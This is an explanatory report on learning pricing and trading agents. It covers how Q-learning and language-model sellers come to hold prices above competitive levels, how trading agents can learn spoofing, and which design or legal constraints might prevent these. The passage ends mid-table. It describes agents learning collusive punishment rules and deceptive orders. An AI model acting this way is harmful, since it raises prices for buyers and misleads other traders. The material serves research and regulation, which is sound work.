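# Design constraints that keep learning pricing and trading agents from colluding or manipulating markets

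## Learning agents in markets and how a constraint on them is judged

A learning agent is a program that takes an action, observes what the action earned, and adjusts its later choices. Firms run such programs to set the prices of petrol, hotel rooms and online goods, and traders can use them to place orders on exchanges. The programmer supplies an objective, usually profit, and the program learns by trial and error how to reach it. The agents of competing sellers can settle on prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate, which economists call algorithmic collusion. A trading agent can learn to place deceptive orders because they are profitable. Researchers, courts and legislators have tried to prevent both by restricting what the agents remember, how far ahead they look, what they see of their rivals, how they learn, what earns them a reward and how often they may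 act.

Many people encounter the problem when they buy petrol. In June 2026 plaintiffs seeking to represent California drivers sued Marathon, Circle K, BP and other companies, which together run more than 1,700 stations in the state, over their use of a pricing program called Kalibrate. According to *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says* (Rico, 2026), the complaint describes software that discourages users from undercutting nearby stations, since that would start a "downward spiral", and a "restoration" tool with which nearly all the stations in an area raise their prices at once. These are allegations, but they do involve a common supplier. Two stations across the road from each other could instead use programs from different vendors that share no data. Each program would read the other station's posted price, try out prices of its own and keep the ones that earn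 most. If both stations ended up charging far more than the competitive price, nobody would have agreed to anything, and it is not obvious what anyone ought to change.

### The standard test market

Most research on this question uses simulated markets, because a simulation lets the researcher compute the competitive price exactly, which is very hard to do for a real street corner. Much of it shares one market, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, made the standard. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products. In every period both choose a price at the same moment, and buyers then take product 1, product 2 or neither. The quantity that seller *i* sells follows a formula known as logit demand:

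$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here *p* is price and *a* is product quality, which is 2 for both sellers. μ, set at 0.25, measures how different the two products seem to buyers. As μ approaches zero, buyers treat the products as interchangeable and the cheaper seller makes all the sales. The appeal of buying nothing, *a*₀, is zero, so the last term equals 1. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so profit per period is (*p*ᵢ − 1)*q*ᵢ.

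The competitive price in this market is about 1.473. When both sellers charge it, neither can gain by changing its own price in a single round (the one-round Nash equilibrium). The monopoly price, which maximizes the sellers' joint profit, is about 1.925. Any price above 1.473 is supracompetitive, regardless of what keeps it there.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.775, which is between those two prices, and each earns 0.322 per period. If one of them cuts its price to 1.60, its profit for that round rises to about 0.353 and the other's drops to about 0.227. If the sellers met only once, this incentive to undercut would bring the price down to 1.473, where each earns 0.223. Sellers who meet repeatedly may earn more by not cutting, provided each has reason to expect the other to respond to a cut today with lower prices in later rounds.

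The agents choose from 15 equally spaced prices ranging from 1.43 to 1.97. The exact competitive price is not among them, which matters when interpreting the results.

Researchers report outcomes on a collusion index, a scale with 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the joint-monopoly outcome. Unfortunately there are two of them. The price version divides the rise in price above 1.473 by the whole distance from 1.473 to 1.925. The profit version does the same with profits, dividing the gain over 0.223 by the distance from there to the monopoly profit of about 0.337. For two sellers charging the same price, the demand formula gives these values:

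| Price charged by both | Units sold per seller | Profit per seller | Index by prices | Index by profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 0.471 | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.700 | 0.435 | 0.304 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.775 | 0.416 | 0.322 | 0.67 | 0.865 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.365 | 0.337 | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ because profit flattens out near the monopoly price. The first increases above the competitive price bring in most of the extra profit, and the last bring in hardly any. Calvano and colleagues measure by profits and report about 0.85. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt the same market, measured by prices and got 0.668. The average price behind their figure is the 1.775 in the table, which gives 0.865 when measured by profits, so the gap of about a fifth between the two reported figures does not mean that the replication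 found less collusion.

The coarse price list adds a smaller distortion. If both agents charge the nearest available price above the competitive one, the profit index is about 0.12, so agents in this market can score 0.1 while competing fully.

### How a Q-learning agent sets its price

Calvano and colleagues gave their sellers Q-learning, one of the oldest and simplest learning methods. The agent keeps a table. Each row is a state, meaning a situation on which the agent can condition its next price; in this market the state is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged last period, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 rows. Each column is a price that the agent could charge now. A cell holds the agent's current estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing well ever after. There are 3,375 cells, and after each period the agent revises exactly one of them:

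$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,p) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',p')\right]$$

The cell is the one for the state *s* the agent was in and the price *p* it charged. The bracket, which represents the new evidence, adds the profit just earned, π, to the highest value in the row for the new state *s*′, which is the agent's current estimate of all future profit. The discount factor δ, at 0.95, sets how much the next period's profit counts relative to this period's. The learning rate α, at 0.15 in the experiment that Calvano and colleagues examine most closely, sets how far the new evidence moves the old estimate.

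For example, if the cell holds 6.00, the agent has just earned 0.322, and the best entry in the new row is 6.20, then the bracket equals 0.322 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.212. The revised cell is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 6.212, or about 6.03, and the other 3,374 cells do not change. Under this method, called realized-payoff updating, the agent learns only from the price it actually charged. An agent that also revises its estimates for the prices it did not charge can reach a quite different outcome.

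An agent that always chose the price with the highest value in its row would never test its low estimates, so it couldn't correct any that were wrong. The agent therefore picks one of the 15 prices at random with a probability that starts at 1 and falls as *e*^(−βt), where *t* counts periods and β is 0.000004. About two choices in three are still random after 100,000 periods, but fewer than one in fifty are after a million.

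The rival affects the update only through the profit π and the state, and no term represents its intentions or interests. Q-learning has been proved to find the best policy under suitable conditions for a single agent in an environment that stays the same. That proof doesn't apply when two such agents learn together, because each keeps changing the other's environment. Researchers have to run the agents to find out what happens.

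### The 2020 experiment

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. A session ended once neither agent's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 consecutive periods, which took from about 400,000 periods to several million. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the profit-based index was between 0.70 and 0.90. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, still well above the competitive level. The agents also responded well to each other. In about half of the sessions examined most closely, each agent's prices were the best available reply to the other's settled behavior, and on average the agents earned only about 0.2 percent less than they could have.

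The experimenters reserve the word collusion for high prices sustained by a reward-punishment scheme, a rule that responds to a rival's price cut with low prices and so makes the cut unprofitable. To test for such a scheme, they waited until a pair of agents had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both go back to setting prices from their own tables. In the next period, the other agent lowered its price by about 13 percent, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the cutter's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

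Lopes de Moraes and De Losso find the same drop and return in 1,024 new pairs. The rival's price fell by 0.303 from an average of 1.775, and in 98 percent of pairs both prices returned to their earlier levels. They deny, however, that this pattern amounts to punishment. Any ban on algorithms that punish price cuts depends on how that dispute is resolved.

In another of the 2020 tests, which has turned out to matter at least as much, the experimenters split up the settled pairs and matched each agent with a partner from a different session. The profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. With learning still switched on, the new pairs climbed almost back to the old level in less than a tenth of the original time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with learning switched off, so the agents could use only what was already in their tables, and the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134.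 Little of what keeps prices high therefore carries over when an agent meets a new opponent.

An obvious objection is that the agents take too long to learn. Even if a period lasted only a few minutes, hundreds of thousands of them would take years, and Calvano and colleagues concede that the time scale remains an open issue. Prices start rising well before the agents settle, and firms can train software before deploying it, though the rematching result suggests that such training may not transfer well. Researchers have since moved to faster learners. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) replaces the table with a modern method, soft actor-critic, for this reason, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) uses language models as the sellers in the same logit market. The 2020 result is best treated as a baseline, a well-understood case of collusion on which to test remedies.

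### Evidence from petrol stations

Simulations prove little about how real sellers behave, and the best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017 and a transparency rule produces detailed public price data. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) could not observe which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in the number of daily price changes, in the speed of response to rivals, and in the reactions to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these sudden changes occurred within four weeks of each other, which was true of roughly a fifth of stations. Stations that adopt may differ from those that do not in ways that also affect margins, so the study used adoption across a station's brand as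 a stand-in for the station's own decision.

Adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent on average, according to Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, two of the study's authors summarizing the version that the *Journal of Political Economy* had accepted. In markets of two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and there the increase was almost 40 percent compared with markets where none had. (The figure of 28 percent for two-station markets, which Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, still give, goes back to an earlier working paper.)

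The pattern is more informative than the size. If the software had only estimated demand better, stations with no competitor nearby should also have gained, but they did not. Where all stations had adopted the software, they also matched a rival's price cuts faster than before, but did not follow increases any faster. Still, nobody outside the companies knows what the programs were doing, or whether neighboring stations ran the same one.

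In Sweden, by contrast, *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) found somewhat lower margins on average at stations that priced with AI. It drew on records of which algorithm each station used and when. Only a handful of stations used AI, however, and most of them presumably faced rivals without it. German margins did not rise in that situation either. Together, the two studies support little more than the claim that pricing software *can* raise margins when competitors all have it.

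### Spoofing, and what the law forbids

In financial markets, an agent can also manipulate prices on its own, without a colluding rival. Many exchanges run on an order book, a list of unmatched offers to buy and sell. Most are limit orders, which specify a quantity and a price. Traders use the book to judge supply and demand, and a spoofer exploits this by placing orders it intends to cancel. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) describes the sequence. A trader who wants to buy cheaply first places a large sell order. This makes supply look heavy, and the price falls. The trader then cancels the order before anyone can fill it and buys at the lower price.

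Regulators treat spoofing as illegal, but sellers can keep prices high without violating the main US antitrust provision on the subject, Section 1 of the Sherman Act. That section applies to agreements between competitors, and sellers who keep prices up merely by watching one another have not made one. The Supreme Court called this practice, known as tacit collusion, "not in itself unlawful" in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson* (1993). Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust 101 Tacit Collusion* cites that ruling alongside a 2015 opinion in which Judge Richard Posner wrote that tacit collusion "probably shouldn't be" a violation.

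One reason for this leniency is that courts find it hard to establish that high prices come from collusion rather than from costs or demand, and hard to devise a remedy. Another is that economists long thought people rarely manage to collude without talking. Clark and Ershov point out that software changes part of this, because a program's pricing rule is written in code that an authority could inspect or test, whereas a human manager's rule is kept in mind.

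Courts are now deciding when competitors may use the same pricing software. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a suit against Las Vegas hotels. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* explains that independent decisions to use the same pricing program did not amount to an agreement without further evidence of one. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a similar claim against Atlantic City casino hotels, in what Paul Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026) calls only the second appellate ruling of its kind. The outcome seems to depend on whether competitors gave the software company non-public data that it then pooled, according to *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners* (Kully and Kadoura, 2026). By that test, two gas stations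 act lawfully if they use separate programs that read only each other's price signs, so a remedy would have to act on the programs themselves.

### What to ask of a constraint

Four questions help to tell whether such a remedy works.

Learning agents can reach high prices by answering each other's price cuts with cuts of their own. They can also reach them without any threat, when their estimates drift upward together. A constraint that prevents one of these may not prevent the other, so an evaluation should check which it prevents.

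The next question is whether prices or deceptive orders fall under the constraint, and by how much compared with the same agents without it. The index needs careful interpretation because agents that choose at random from the 15 prices charge about 1.70 on average, halfway up the price scale. A constraint that only makes the agents' choices more random can therefore leave prices high without any coordination.

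Researchers usually train and test the same pair of agents, but the rematching results show that much of the behavior can be specific to that pair. Low prices between two agents that learned together under a constraint are therefore weak evidence of how either would behave against a rival it hadn't trained with, especially one without the constraint.

A constraint is also judged by the losses it would impose even on an honest seller or trader, such as slower reactions to a change in costs, poorer estimates of demand, or worse prices when filling a client's order. The profit a seller loses when collusion ends doesn't count, because buyers get it back and more of them buy. In the test market, the two sellers together serve about 94 percent of potential buyers at the competitive price and 73 percent at the monopoly price.

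## Banning algorithms that punish price cuts

If learning agents keep prices high by answering each other's price cuts with cuts of their own, legislators could outlaw pricing rules that do this. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) proposed such a ban and described how courts might apply it. The ban makes sense only if agents that reach high prices actually punish price cuts, and researchers disagree about whether they do.

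### The proposal

Harrington, an economist, wants to outlaw reward-punishment schemes rather than high prices, which a government price floor would also produce. He argues that US law penalizes the communication through which firms usually arrive at such schemes because courts can't observe a manager's strategy. If one petrol station raises its price and the station opposite follows, the second may have accepted an invitation to collude, or both may be passing on a rise in the wholesale price. The posted prices look the same in both cases. If software sets the prices, an authority could examine its strategy directly.

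Harrington would therefore make certain pricing algorithms illegal per se, without requiring proof of harm in each case. A firm would be liable for using one even if it never communicated with its competitors and its managers did not know what the software had learned. Since Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, he would base the ban on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues instead that existing antitrust law already covers tacit collusion by algorithms, because the assumptions that excuse tacit collusion by humans do not apply to software.

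Harrington illustrates the ban with a market in which two firms each choose between a low and a high price. One firm's profit per period is:

| | Rival charges low | Rival charges high |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges low | 2 | 6 |
| Firm charges high | 1 | 4 |

The low price is the competitive one, since a firm earns more by charging it whatever its rival does. But both firms earn more when both charge the high price than when both charge the low one. One rule that might keep both prices high is to charge the high price if the two firms' prices matched last period and the low price if they differed. If both firms follow this rule, then after a price cut they both charge the low price for one period and return to the high price.

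In this small market, Harrington would ban any rule that makes a firm's price depend on its rival's past prices. He does not recommend such a broad ban for real markets, where a seller may need rivals' prices to estimate its own demand.

Learning agents do find the one-period rule. Harrington summarizes an early experiment by Calvano's group in which Q-learning agents in the two-price market used the rule 43 percent of the time and priced competitively 18 percent of the time. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learning agents in another simple market learned a rule of this kind, which game theorists call "win-stay lose-shift".

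### How punishment can sustain a high price

The simplest punishing rule is the trigger strategy, which goes back to work by the economist James Friedman in 1971. Each firm charges the high price until somebody undercuts, and from then on everybody charges the competitive price forever. Let δ be the discount factor. A firm that sticks to the high price in Harrington's market earns 4 in every period. A firm that cuts earns 6 once and 2 in every period after that. Cutting doesn't pay if

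$$\frac{4}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 6 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, if } \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A shorter punishment can also work if the firm that cut its price loses more from the punishment than it gained from the cut. Harrington says that one period is enough for a firm that cares enough about the future, but with his numbers it is not quite enough. The firm gains 2 now and loses 2 a period later, and any discounting makes the later loss smaller than the gain. Two periods would be enough for a discount factor above about 0.62.

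The threat is much stronger in the standard test market. A seller that cuts its price from 1.775 to 1.60 gains 0.031 in profit. If both sellers then charge the competitive price for one period, it loses 0.094, even after applying a discount factor of 0.95.

The threat also has to be credible, because punishing reduces the punisher's own profits too. A threat to return to the competitive price is credible, since no seller can gain by changing its own price there. A harsher punishment, such as prices below cost, gives the punisher a reason to stop early. In the 1980s the economist Dilip Abreu showed how to solve this with what he called penal codes, which prescribe a path of high prices and a spell of very low ones after any departure from it. If a seller refuses to take part in the punishment, the spell starts again, so each seller has a reason to go along with the low prices in order to return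 to the high ones sooner.

Both types of rule respond when a seller leaves the prescribed path, and the response makes leaving unprofitable. Both can also respond to deviations other than price cuts, which matters for interpreting the experiments.

### How an authority would look for the rule

Harrington describes two methods. An authority could inspect the code without running it, which is feasible for a Q-learning agent because its table contains its entire strategy. Neural networks are far harder to interpret, so Harrington expects authorities to run the program instead, feeding it past prices, costs and demand conditions and recording the prices it returns. To isolate its response to competitors, they could change only the rival's last price.

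This kind of testing cannot cover every possible input, and an agent that keeps learning may no longer have the rule it used during the period under investigation. But a clear test would let firms check their own software regularly. Developers could also discourage the forbidden behavior from the start, for instance by penalizing retaliation during training.

To decide which rules to prohibit, Harrington suggests comparing how often a definition catches the guilty and the innocent:

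$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\Pr(\text{algorithm falls under the ban} \mid \text{it is collusive})}{\Pr(\text{algorithm falls under the ban} \mid \text{it is competitive})}$$

A definition that covered 80 of every 100 collusive algorithms and 10 of every 100 competitive ones would have a ratio of 8. Harrington is hopeful that a high ratio is possible. Firms adopt pricing software to estimate demand, find the best price for current conditions, adjust it quickly and tailor it to individual customers. None of these tasks requires influencing what rivals will charge, which is what collusion consists of. He presents this as a first impression that needs rigorous study.

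His proposed study would begin with simulated markets in which some agents end up charging high prices and others competitive ones. Researchers would look for properties found only in the agents that charge high prices. They would then exclude pricing rules with those properties, retrain the agents, and check that high prices become rarer and that competitive prices are not distorted.

### An audit of 1,024 trained pairs

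Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conducted the most thorough search for a punishing rule. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents for two million periods each and also saw the familiar pattern, in which prices drop after a forced cut and then return. They then switched learning off and tested whether this reaction is a punishment.

One test forced an agent to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period instead of cutting it. Its rival still responded by charging less, about 1.51 compared with 1.78 before. This happened in 960 pairs. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) had already found that price rises set off price wars, and that agents may settle on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalize departures from them.

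A human cartel has no obvious reason to punish a member for charging too much, since the others gain customers. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) reply in *Algorithmic collusion* that a trigger strategy can treat every departure from the collusive price alike, though they find it puzzling that agents would learn this by trial and error. The finding that agents also punish price increases makes it less likely that the punishment developed to deter price cuts, but does not rule this out.

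Another test paired each of the 2,048 agents with a scripted opponent that charged a high price until the agent undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Seventy-seven percent of the agents undercut it within four periods and never returned to cooperating. Against a wider set of nine scripted opponents, the average price index was 0.155, and no opponent brought it above 0.22.

These numbers are better evidence of whether agents respond to threats than of whether they make them. Because learning was turned off, the agents also could not discover what the opponent would do. Still, a seller using a textbook trigger strategy could not have kept most of them in a cartel.

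The return to high prices was weak evidence. With both tables fixed, each of the 225 possible pairs of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so prices must eventually become constant or repeat in a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of algorithms, all 225 starting points led to the same constant prices or cycle, so prices would have returned there after any disturbance. Even pairs of algorithms with random numbers in their tables returned to their earlier prices in 70 percent of trials, taking about 14 periods, compared with 99 percent and about five periods for trained pairs.

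Calvano and colleagues had seen the same thing in 2020, when 92 percent of their sessions returned to the long-run prices from every possible state. They took this as a sign that the agents had learned to resume cooperation. They also pointed out that after a small forced price cut, both agents go even lower before they recover, which would be odd if prices were simply drifting back to their long-run level.

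Pricing rules can have a single attractor and still punish price cuts. In Harrington's market, two firms using the one-period rule return to the high price from all four states, and that rule is designed to punish. So the audit gives reason to doubt that a return of prices proves a rule is punishing, but it does not prove that no such rule is present.

A seller that maximizes its current profit lowers its price smoothly and predictably as its rival's price falls. The agents' tables matched that pattern only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.18 and a range from −0.70 to 0.84 across individual agents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also wrote two punishing rules by hand into tables of the same size, and both worked as intended, so the format can hold a clean punishing rule even though training did not produce one.

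### Which price cuts the agents deter

Punishment in the economic sense has to make cheating unprofitable. Den Boer and co-authors had shown that strategies that are not reward-punishment schemes can produce the whole pattern, in which one seller is forced to cut its price, the rival cuts its own, prices recover and the forced cut loses money. They concluded that a proper test has to check every way one seller could deviate, and they did this for markets with two prices. With 15 prices there are far too many strategies to list, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate the best one directly because a rival with a fixed table responds predictably.

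Whether cheating is profitable depends on what the cheater does next. When an agent cut its price for one period and then went back to its old table, the cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 percent. It brought in 0.035 on average and cost 0.208 in later periods. The best long-run plan against the same rival, including all the rival's reactions, earned 17.5 percent more than the agent's existing behavior. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already doing the best they could, and only one pair had two such agents.

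The agents therefore deter a seller that cuts its price once and then returns to its earlier pricing, but usually not one that plans ahead. On this account, prices stay high because the agents stop exploring before they find the better plan.

This seems to contradict the 2020 finding that agents earned only about 0.2 percent less than they could have. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the older figure as what an agent could gain by departing once from the settled price path and then behaving as usual. A plan that keeps departing from that path can earn much more. To check whether their fixed training time explained the difference, they also retrained five pairs of agents under the original stopping rule. The average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 percent.

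Their rematching test, in which the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, shows the same problem. The index was still only 0.138 when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so the agents' failure to cooperate with new partners was not merely the result of having learned different high prices. Eschenbaum and co-authors had earlier run a rematching test with learning off and 20 possible prices, and their agents also fell back to competitive prices on average. The researchers attributed this to overfitting, meaning that each agent had adapted to the quirks of one opponent.

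A regulator that tested one firm's software in isolation could therefore get the wrong answer about the market it operates in.

The audit also varied the number of available prices. The price index averaged 0.64 with 15 prices, 0.33 with 50, and 0.23 with 200. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso expected this, since a finer grid spreads the same amount of exploration over more states. A table for 200 prices has eight million cells and the agents trained for two million periods, so at least three-quarters of the cells were never updated. Longer training, or a learning method that generalizes from one price to the next, might restore the higher prices, so these results don't establish that real sellers' algorithms, which can charge any price to the cent, are safe from collusion.

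### The case for genuine punishment

Calvano and colleagues defended the original interpretation in 2023. They distinguish genuine collusion, which punishment sustains, from spurious collusion, in which agents miss chances to earn more. If the high prices in their experiments came from spurious collusion, they should also appear where punishment is impossible. In a market with identical products and a unit cost of 1, agents that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish price cuts, almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Agents that did remember past prices and had a high enough discount factor earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profits.

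This held for agents that explored by choosing prices at random. Agents that explored because they started with inflated estimates of what each price would earn ended up charging high prices even without memory.

The comparison is good evidence that the high prices in the standard market depend on the agents' ability to respond to each other. It doesn't establish that the responses would deter a clever cheater, so it doesn't conflict with the audit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the deterrence as incomplete because it works against a one-period price cut but not against the best plan for cheating. In the 2020 experiment, settings that produced harsher punishments also tended to produce higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76. Some of that correlation may be automatic, because prices that start higher have further to fall.

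More modern agents might be better at punishing price cuts. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* tested soft actor-critic agents in the standard market. Each agent has one neural network that estimates the value of each price and another that chooses the price. It can charge any amount within a range, and learning about one price also changes its estimates for nearby prices. After 50,000 periods, 36 percent of forced one-period cuts were unprofitable. (The abstract gives this as a share of simulations, but it is a share of cuts by individual agents.) The rival punished these unprofitable cuts for one period, then gradually raised its price again. When the cuts were extended to five periods, 83 percent of them remained unprofitable.

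In one run that the study examined in detail, the agents returned to high prices after a small price change but settled near the competitive price after a large one. This behavior looks more like a deliberate rule than anything in the audit does. Q-learning agents, by contrast, cut prices by about the same amount whatever the size of the change.

The 36 percent figure is nevertheless hard to interpret. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41 percent of cuts were unprofitable. At such prices there is little extra profit to lose, so a cut can be unprofitable even if rivals don't punish it. Most of the profitable cuts also gained almost nothing, and the median gain across all cases was 0.003 percent.

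The average profit index was about 0.30, below the 0.40 that two sellers would score by choosing prices at random. The study also did not calculate the best long-run plan against each agent or rematch the agents, which are the tests that the Q-learning pairs failed.

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) calculated best responses to trained agents and found that some Q-learning agents keep prices high even against an opponent that plays the best possible strategy against them. These agents deter cheating, but Luo and colleagues found no sign in any pair that the threats were credible, meaning that carrying them out would be in the punisher's own interest.

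Probably only a minority of agents have a punishing rule in the full economic sense. Most Q-learning agents have something weaker, a reaction that makes an isolated price cut unprofitable but that an opponent with more foresight could exploit.

### What a ban would catch

The drafters of the law would have to decide whether the weaker reaction counts as punishment. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses a definition that a court could apply more easily, with a test close to the one Harrington had in mind. Tran and Yu copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single period, and compare the rival's next price in the copy with its next price in the original. The rival's response counts as enforcement if it is larger than the response of a seller that only maximizes its current profit, and if the price cut is unprofitable.

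Besides Q-learning agents, the experiments included small language models trained by trial and error against different opponents. The response below is the rival's price cut divided by the cut that provoked it, so 1 means the rival matched the cut in full. Each language model row comes from one training run.

| Agents | Response to a cut | Index by profits | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained against its own copies | 0.00 | 0.10 | Unclear |
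| Language model trained against a seller that copies its last price | 0.00 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Language model trained against a seller that undercuts | 1.00 | 0.96 | No |
| Q-learning agents | 1.30 | 0.86 | No |

The Q-learning agents punish by this test, even though the audit found no proper punishment scheme in agents of the same type. A ban that required proof of full deterrence would exempt most of them, and a firm could perversely defend itself by arguing that its software is too easy to exploit. The looser definition is probably more useful to a regulator, because buyers pay the high prices whether or not the threat of punishment would deter an ideal opponent.

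Even the looser definition would miss many algorithms that charge high prices without punishing price cuts. The two language models in the middle rows earned the same profits with copies of themselves, but only one responded to a price cut. The other had learned to charge a high price because its training opponent would have copied any reduction, and it kept charging a high price even when no opponent would punish a cut.

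Similarly, in the actor-critic study, a different learning method called proximal policy optimization reached a profit index above 0.80 within about 5,000 periods by charging high prices unconditionally. Agents can also drift to high prices together through coupling, which involves no threat of punishment for an authority to find.

A ban on using competitors' past prices as an input, as in Harrington's two-price example, would also miss some collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that agents can learn to punish themselves, using a scheme that ignores what the rival does. An inspector who checked only whether the program uses competitors' prices would not detect this scheme. Eschenbaum and co-authors found that collusion even became more robust to new partners when each agent could see only its own last price.

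Enforcement would also have to continue after a firm withdrew the offending agent, because agents that keep learning can return to high prices with its replacement. Harrington wanted an experiment that retrains agents with rules that punish price cuts excluded from the start, which would show whether a permanent constraint works better. Neither the audit nor the actor-critic study included this experiment.

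Another problem with the ban is that honest sellers also respond to price cuts. In the pricing game that Tran and Yu used, a seller that maximizes only its current profit lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 times a rival's cut, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price lowers its own by the full amount, as does the language model that Tran and Yu classify as enforcing a cartel. That model had learned to match cuts because its training opponent kept undercutting it, and the effect on collusion was a by-product. The German petrol stations whose margins rose had also begun to match price cuts faster, as drivers would hope competing stations would do.

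Forbidding all responses to price cuts would avoid these distinctions, but buyers would pay more. Suppose a seller's costs fall and it reduces its price from the competitive 1.473 to 1.30. Under the standard market's demand formula, the other seller's most profitable response is to charge about 1.405. If the law kept that seller's price at 1.473, its profit would be only about 2 percent lower, but its customers would pay about 5 percent more. A law could instead permit any response up to the one that maximizes current profit. The authority would then have to estimate demand in each market to find the limit, and the law would still prohibit price-matching guarantees.

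## Removing an agent's memory of past prices

An authority can enforce a ban on punishing rivals for price cuts only if it can recognize the punishment. Removing the information that punishment requires might be simpler. An agent with no record of last period's prices cannot detect whether its rival has just cut its price, so it cannot respond to the cut.

A Q-learning agent's state stores its memory of past prices. In the standard market, removing that memory shrinks the agent's Q-table from 225 rows to one, which holds one estimate for each of the 15 prices.

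Several experiments suggest that removing this memory works. In the 2020 experiment on the standard market, agents without memory earned only slightly more than the coarse price list would explain. In the market with identical products, the memoryless agents of Calvano and colleagues had settled one step above cost, and offering 100 prices instead of 15 almost closed that gap. *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum* (2026) finds the same among simulated wireless companies choosing from ten prices. Companies with no price history settled on the lowest price, the competitive one, and longer histories led to higher prices, though each result averages only six runs.

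### What one period of memory allows

One period of memory is enough to sustain a lasting punishment under the trigger strategy, in which each agent charges the high price only when everybody charged it last period. The agent soon loses its record of the original price cut, but the low prices that follow can serve as that record, so every period of competitive prices leads to another.

In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) work out which Q-learning tables produce this strategy and two others. Their agents explore until a deadline, then always charge the price with the highest estimated value.

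| Strategy | Price with the highest estimate | After a price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Naive collusion | The high price, whatever happened last period | Nothing changes |
| Grim trigger | The high price if everybody charged it last period, otherwise the competitive price | Competitive prices forever |
| Increasing prices | The next price up if everybody charged the same step of a price ladder, otherwise the competitive price | Competitive prices, then a gradual climb |

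For each strategy, Chica and colleagues also assume that all sellers charged the high price in the last period of exploration, and that no alternative to it looks too good. After a period of high prices, the estimate for any other price *p* must satisfy

$$Q(p) < \frac{\pi_{\text{high}}}{1-\delta},$$

where π is the profit per period when everybody charges the high price and δ is the discount factor. With both sellers at 1.775 in the standard market, the limit is 0.322/0.05, or 6.44. As the agents go on charging the high price, its own estimate moves toward 6.44, and an alternative with a higher estimate would eventually overtake it.

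Naive collusion is not an equilibrium, because a seller could undercut without consequences. The grim trigger strategy is an equilibrium if the agents give enough weight to the future. In the standard market, a discount factor of about 0.24 is enough to sustain a price of 1.775, and the agents' discount factor is 0.95.

Learning can also produce a more forgiving rule. The Q-learning agent in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) uses a version of Harrington's one-period rule, so it returns to the monopoly price after one period of low prices.

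These results show what a one-period memory can sustain, but not how often agents learn it. Chica and colleagues prove that agents whose estimates all start at zero can lock in a high price, but the proof relies on every seller happening to draw that price in every period of exploration. With two sellers and 15 prices, the probability it guarantees is at most 1 in 50,625, and the same argument shows that agents can lock in the competitive price. Lock-in also requires exploration to end. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026), agents with one period of memory explore at a constant rate, and they keep moving between strategies instead of settling.

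Agents on the lucky path charge the high price because they have never tried undercutting it. Their memory plays no part, so an agent without memory, whose table has a single row, could get stuck in the same way.

### How agents without memory reach high prices

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found a way for memoryless agents to keep returning to high prices without such luck. They call it spontaneous coupling. One of their examples has two sellers with no costs, each charging either 0.50 or 2. Buyers go to the cheaper seller, or divide equally if the prices match, and they buy more when the lower price is 0.50. One seller's profit per period is:

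| | Rival charges 0.50 | Rival charges 2 |
|---|---|---|
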